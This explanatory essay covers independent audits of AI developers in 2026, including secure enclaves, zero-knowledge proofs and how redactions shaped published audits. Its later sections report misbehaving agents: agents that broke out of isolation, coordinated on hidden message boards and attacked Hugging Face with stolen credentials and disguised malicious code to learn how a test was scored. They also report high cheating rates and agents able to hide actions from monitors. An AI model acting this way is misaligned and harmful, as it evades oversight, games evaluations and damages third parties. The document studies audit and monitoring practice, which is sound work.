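Suppose an auditor can find a problem only by comparing two particular documents. If four auditors divide the documents at random, the chance that the same person gets both is only about one in four. A lead auditor with access to all the documents could compare the two, but could also leak the whole set.

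Splitting secrets among several auditors doesn't always reduce the expected damage from leaks. If each quarter of the secrets would do a quarter of the harm, four people who each have a 1% chance of leaking one quarter do as much expected harm as one person with a 1% chance of leaking them all. Splitting helps when the pieces are much less dangerous apart. For example, one auditor could learn where the developer stores its weights, and another how it checks the identity of people who open the store. The same auditor should see both the logs and the settings, because they need to be compared. The lead auditor should decide how to split the work, because a developer could easily separate two documents that together would reveal a problem.

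### Summaries written by an AI system

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. For instance, a model might read a year of staff messages and summarise only those about unmonitored agents, without naming anyone. This would protect employees' privacy and any unrelated trade secrets.

The auditor would have to trust the model to notice everything relevant and describe it fairly. If the developer supplied the model and wrote its instructions, the auditor would in effect be reading the developer's own account of its records. The auditor should therefore choose the model and write its instructions.

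The auditor should also test the summaries, perhaps by adding 20 relevant messages to the archive and counting how many the model reports. Someone the developer trusts could then read a random sample of the messages the model left out. If the sample had 300 messages and all were irrelevant, up to about 1% of the other omitted messages could still be relevant. In an archive of a million messages, that could be about 10,000 messages, including the March email.

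AI summaries may be good for finding leads, but they are a poor basis for concluding that there is nothing to find. When a conclusion depends on a particular message, the auditor should be able to see the original.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to an enclave, which outputs who has more money, deletes the balances and shuts down.

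The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that chip's signature. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that opened the machine and read its memory would find only scrambled data.

An enclave audit also relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly create another file with the same one. An audit might work as follows, with invented and much shortened hashes:

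1. The developer calculates the hash of its model's weights, 7c41, and publishes it.
2. The auditor writes 500 secret test questions and the code that scores the answers, and publishes their hash, b92e.
3. One of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result.
4. Both sides check the signature and compare the software's hash with that of the software they agreed to use. If it matches, they encrypt the weights and tests so that only the enclave can read them, and send them in.
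5. The enclave checks that the files match 7c41 and b92e, runs the tests and deletes the files. It then signs a statement that model 7c41 gave 12 unsafe answers to the 500 questions in b92e.
6. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the two hashes against the published ones.

Unlike a monitored laptop, the enclave protects the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. It hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. It also prevents the developer from secretly substituting a safer model during the test, and the auditor from changing the questions after seeing the score.

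Step 4 is probably the hardest to get right, because an enclave that runs bad software could still send the weights or tests to someone else. Trask and colleagues recommend software that anyone can rebuild from public source code and check against the signed hash. If either side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can restrict the hidden part to a list of functions that can't send data out.

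### What a signed score doesn't prove

The signature doesn't show that the tests are good. An auditor could get an equally valid signature with 500 easy questions, and readers couldn't tell because the questions are secret. As with any safety test, the score may also mean little outside the settings the auditor tried.

The signature also doesn't show that the public is using model 7c41. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the product in an enclave too. Before answering users, the enclave would check that the model's hash matched the audited one. Each answer would then come with a signature linking it to the model and its audit result. The developer's filters and hidden instructions would need similar checks.

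The signature also doesn't show how many times the developer tried. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. Suppose a developer did this with 27 equally safe versions, each averaging 20 unsafe answers to 500 questions. By luck alone, the best of the 27 would typically give about 12, as in the example, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the auditor could publish a record of every test when it starts, rather than only the finished ones.

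### Pilots with public and private models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). No participant risked real secrets, because the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests.

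The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave received the files, ran the test and returned the result in 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the code. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would often want to hide.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it. But it did not achieve the main goal of protecting both sides' actual secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

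Google came much closer in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing standards, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested for harmful content relevant to that country. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

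Trask and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too difficult to replace with public code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they got the same hash.

Google's role was probably the biggest weakness. An enclave's protection normally assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the user. Here, Google ran the cloud, owned the model under test, and signed and verified the statement about the enclave's software. Using another company's cloud and an outside verifier would have made the result easier to trust.

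The main published account of the pilot is a paper written by people who took part in it. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, and they also include Miles Brundage of AVERI, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The 2024 pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data, and the pilot's researchers warn that even the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information.

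Interest in the method is growing, though. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would study it with OpenMined. Anthropic is researching similar technology for its own servers, partly to protect its weights from theft. If developers install this hardware for their own security, using it for audits will cost them much less.

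### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of running Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models, so they used an ordinary processor and compressed the model to fit.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on a general-knowledge test |
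| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost of using the enclave as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the graphics processor.

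Even so, using an enclave adds little to the cost of an audit. Producing 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours and cost less than $6, while the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000. The overhead matters far more if the developer also has to serve every customer from an enclave, which it would need to do to prove that customers are using the audited model.

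Newer hardware should make this practical. NVIDIA says the enclave in its H100 chip causes a slowdown of less than 5%. Schnabl and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a finished system with such chips could have an overhead as low as five times.

The compression is a more serious problem for an auditor. An enclave can prove that a compressed model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the uncompressed one, partly because of the compression. If an audit covers only the compressed version, the developer shouldn't advertise the result as its product's score.

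Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack the enclaves themselves. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips lets readers choose which signature to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that any one broken chip could then leak the secrets. If each of three enclaves had a 2% chance of being insecure, the chance of a leak would rise to about 6%.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

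A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Ben because he is colour-blind. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned which ball is red.

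A developer could similarly prove that a model with secret weights got a certain score. No one would have to trust a chip manufacturer, because the security comes from mathematics. But in the usual arrangement, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes, only the weights are private and the test data is part of the public statement, so the developer would see the auditor's questions.

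*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies these proofs to training. The developer publishes commitments (which work much like the hashes above) to its training data and weights, then proves that it produced those weights by training on that data. Outsiders can ask, for example, whether the data included a copyrighted picture, and check a proof of the answer.

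Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed that this could work for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, with little or no loss of accuracy. Their method keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's architecture. Anthropic won't show its architecture even to METR's embedded team, so it would probably reject this method.

The method is also far from practical for frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues say one system for proving what a model answered is orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes that researchers still need to scale beyond toy examples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a recent attempt to make such proofs efficient for large language models.

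*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which people don't want to trust any hardware and may need to check the evidence again later. For now, such an audit could realistically cover only a small model or a narrow question.

### Deciding what to publish

Isaac and colleagues say that previously either evaluators had to show the developer their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights, and that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise". This claim is reasonable for tests that produce a score, although the pilot required some trust in Google. But much of an audit consists of interviewing people, reading emails and judging what the company should have done, which an enclave can't do.

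An enclave could still help with some of the company's records. In the invented audit, the developer withheld one project's logs of 100,000 actions, so the unmonitored share of all actions could be anywhere from 32% to 48%. The auditor could run a short program in an enclave to count the unmonitored actions in those logs without showing anyone the logs. If the program counted 30,000, the overall share would be 220,000 out of 600,000, or about 37%. The count wouldn't show whether the developer had deleted some of the logs first, so the auditor would need to compare the total with other records.

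Someone would still have to decide whether the public hears about the 37%. In OpenMined's system, both sides must approve the code and agree who will receive the result before the code runs. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off. A developer could use these powers to refuse an unwelcome test, stop it halfway or keep the score private. The paper on Google's pilot describes how the test worked but gives no safety scores, so readers can't tell from it how safe the model is.

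The auditor and developer can agree before a test on when to publish its result. Schnabl and colleagues' system automatically publishes the signed result in a public log, so nobody can hold back a score because it is bad. This is a good default, except when a test might reveal an unfixed vulnerability. The auditor and developer could then agree on a later date, as long as they choose it before they know the result.

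## What redactions and summaries left out of the audits of 2026

In most of the deep audits of 2026, the developer could remove material before the report was made public. Readers can't easily tell whether this hid anything they needed. But the auditors have described the terms they accepted and where they withheld detail, and in a few cases a reviewer read both the full and redacted text. The table begins with the clearest of these cases, which dates from October 2025.

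| Audit | Evidence the auditor saw | Who could redact | Grounds | Could the auditor disclose redactions? | What the public received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, some internal documents and test data, staff interviews | Anthropic | Risk of misuse; commercial sensitivity | Yes, and Anthropic asked METR to judge them | Anthropic's report with marked redactions, and METR's review |
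| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information | Each company, for information about itself | Any non-public information | Yes, but METR noted only those it considered highly relevant | A long report that the companies had no right to approve |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Yes, in agreed wording or through a general statement | A 91-page report |
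| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI | Sensitive information | No | A broad summary |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI, on request | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo can explain their effect | Two reports, still to come |

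### A reviewer who read both versions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

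The reviewers found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had removed details of how it trains models and filters their data, how its models differ from one another, and how far some internal research had got. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each removal where it occurred, so readers know that nothing else was removed without notice.

One group of redactions affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed some of its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was similar to Opus 4. METR recommended summarising what was missing, so the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. METR agreed that the number should stay secret, but relied partly on redacted information when it accepted that the low-risk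 conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers can't check that step, but they know to be cautious about it.

METR received Anthropic's answers to its questions, an internal review of the report, some of the evidence behind an earlier safety decision, and unredacted samples from tests of the models' behaviour. However, it could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on.

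An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. METR explains that Anthropic addressed many of its points during the review. The counts might also fall this way if a reviewer had merely softened its criticism, and people who read only the final version can't tell which happened.

METR handled this better in 2026, when it published both its original and updated reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) recommends the original review to readers because that version assesses the report as Anthropic first supplied it. METR also published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) says that both documents explain how the reviews differ. Readers can therefore see which criticisms disappeared after Anthropic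 responded.

Anthropic has kept inviting comment on its redactions. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 says that technical employees and some outside reviewers would have access to the removed text, and that all the reviewers would be asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic removes commercial information only where publication would reveal secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The test is reasonable, although Anthropic applies it first.

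These reviews are the best evidence that developers can redact honestly. But they cover reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, and Anthropic knew that METR would comment on every redaction, which may have kept the redactions small.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

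METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies couldn't veto the text, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, which gave them a lot of control over what went into it. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. It admits that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

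An auditor who judges each removed detail separately could honestly call all of them immaterial, even if they matter a good deal together. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring is poor, and the company removes ten details, each of which is 1.2 times as likely to turn up at a company with poor monitoring as at one with good monitoring. Any one of these details would raise the reader's estimate only to about 23%. If the details are independent, all ten together would multiply the odds by about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰) and raise the estimate to about 61%.

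METR had seen the missing details, so its conclusions could still take them into account. The omissions affect readers who want to judge the evidence for themselves, including other auditors.

The companies could also leave the project without an announcement at any time before they approved the release of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. A company that expected embarrassing results would have had the best reason to leave, so the companies that stayed may look safer than the industry as a whole.

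METR says it offered this exit partly because it needs good relationships with companies. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful auditor would drop such claims anyway, but METR may have been less strict with flattering claims of the same quality, and outsiders can't check.

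METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This seems a bigger loss, because a regulator that can inspect only one developer this year needs to know which has the weakest monitoring, and so does a customer choosing between two suppliers.

The companies' cooperation did produce useful evidence. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that the breadth and depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also had more editorial independence than in those projects, and it stands by its conclusions.

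METR did not have that independence in its next published evaluation of an OpenAI model. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had provided the raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. Because of the sensitive information involved, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. The post still disclosed that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Requiring approval therefore doesn't always keep bad news out of a report, but readers would never learn of a post that OpenAI had refused to approve.

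### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the terms of an audit shaped its findings. It investigates how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored.

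On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in an earlier METR proposal for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

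The investigation covered events up to July 13. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

These limits probably kept more from readers than the redactions did. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even an unredacted report could neither support nor refute his allegation, because the investigators had agreed not to ask about a broader pattern.

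OpenAI also chose the roughly 285 transcripts that the investigators worked with on their first two visits, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back on August 15 and 16 and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. OpenAI had found these with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

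The extra visits considerably changed the investigators' understanding. At first, for instance, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages meant a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the collective work.

The investigators checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor who depends on a developer to select the evidence could use a similar check.

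The investigators never got access to the internal research model that roughly 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI had since deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't put it in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs this kind of test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

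Wijk and colleagues also couldn't recheck everything after they left OpenAI's offices. They later added one anecdote about an agent that seemed willing to sacrifice its own chance of success for the group, but they couldn't confirm that the agent had done so.

The investigation is also a real example of the problem with AI-written summaries. The agents that analysed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reporting on. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

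### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each redaction. They said nothing else important was missing, but that assurance covers only their own conclusions.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. The brackets are a good way to mark a change without interrupting the reader. But a paraphrase depends on how the investigators understood the original, and the exact words can matter for judging whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong.

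OpenAI also removed some figures, such as how often the agents' working environments had reset themselves. The investigators did not think the missing details about resets mattered for understanding the incident. They also warned that they may have rounded some numbers in a way they deliberately did not describe, so readers shouldn't try to calculate anything precise from that graph.

Another redaction removed context about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. This context might help explain why the agents behaved as they did, but the investigators had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose in training. A redaction can therefore leave an auditor's conclusions unaffected and still hide something readers want to know. When the agreed questions are narrower, a developer can remove more without affecting the answers, and the auditor can more easily sign a reassuring statement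 about the redactions.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

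### The same summer under different terms

METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring overlapped with their Hugging Face investigation, which was also at OpenAI. The two nonprofits could disclose redactions in one report but not in the other.

The difference is hard to explain by security concerns. The monitoring pilot found flaws that an attacker might have exploited, which is a good reason to remove the details. But an attacker would learn very little from a sentence saying that the summary omitted some details at OpenAI's request.

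The summary was still much more informative than the one in the invented audit. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, the researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. They also disclosed that agents could in principle have hidden hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. A member of the public could conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps.

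However, the estimate leaves a wide range, from 6% to 25%, for the share of traffic that was not eligible for monitoring. To judge how serious that gap was, a reader would also need to know what the unmonitored agents were doing. The monitor could also miss harmful activity in eligible traffic.

The figures were also out of date when METR and Redwood published them on October 22. They described the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI had since expanded it. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. The three-month delay is easier to defend than the lack of a follow-up test. OpenAI needed time to close the gaps, but readers can't tell whether it succeeded.

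UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays a CNBC story, reports that METR and Redwood did not intend the pilot to provide full public transparency. The pilot was a test of working arrangements, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not being a public audit. Readers of the summary still can't tell whether OpenAI removed a few file names or a major finding from it.

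### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms on redaction are clearly better than those of the summer pilot. thezvi reports that a team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

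Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it.

The rule that Apollo can publish what employees say only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof is more worrying. The rule has a fair reason, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

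In the invented audit, an email proved that engineers had known about the monitoring gap since March. If they had discussed it only verbally, an auditor under Apollo's terms would need the developer's attestation to publish the date. The developer would have strong reasons to decline, and the public might then learn only that the auditor couldn't establish when staff found out. Without access to OpenAI's internal Slack, Apollo would also struggle to find independent evidence of what employees knew.

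Employees may also find it hard to speak to Apollo privately. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer would probably hesitate to report a manager's mistake under this rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

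The other three agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second review of monitoring, and have not settled what it will cover.

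Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to thezvi, Transluce won't be able to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because an internal model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so under the same rule the public would not have seen the most important results of that investigation.

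Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Its work is closer to consulting than to an audit, though it may make the models safer.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

thezvi quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. They argue that these arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and that the company has retreated from Sam Altman's promise in September of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and "nobody had a good answer".

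thezvi describes all three as recently fired, ostensibly over inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and thinks this could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. A sceptic might discount the opinions of people who left on bad terms. But much of their criticism concerns terms that the companies themselves have disclosed, so readers can assess it without trusting them.

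Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale similarly complained to NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots".

thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If so, the company in the invented audit could pass assessments like these while its claim to monitor every agent remained false. Better rules on redaction can't fix this, because nobody would have looked for the false claim in the first place.

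OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is a fair defence of starting with limited pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access if the company wasn't ready to provide it.

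If Apollo began work when OpenAI signed the agreement, its four months will end around March 2027. Until its reports appear, outsiders cannot judge how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions.

### Measuring what is missing

METR has admitted twice, in the Frontier Risk Report and in the Hugging Face investigation, that its relationships with developers affected its judgement. These admissions are fairly credible because they make METR's own work look less independent. But they don't show how large the effect was. They are consistent with METR having softened a few adjectives or having left out a page of criticism. Other auditors may have yielded to developers more often without disclosing it.

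Counting black bars wouldn't settle the matter either. One missing number can change a conclusion, while 20 missing file names may change nothing.

A developer and its auditor could measure the effect of redactions by giving the public version of an old report to ten experts and the full version to ten others under confidentiality agreements. Both groups would answer the same questions, such as how likely it is that an agent could have avoided the monitor for a week. If the average answers were 20% and 22%, the redactions probably hid little of importance, but if they were 20% and 60%, readers needed the missing material. With only ten people in each group, the test would reliably detect only large differences, which are the ones that matter.

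OpenAI's 61-page monitoring report would be a good place to start, once someone outside the company has confirmed that the repairs work.
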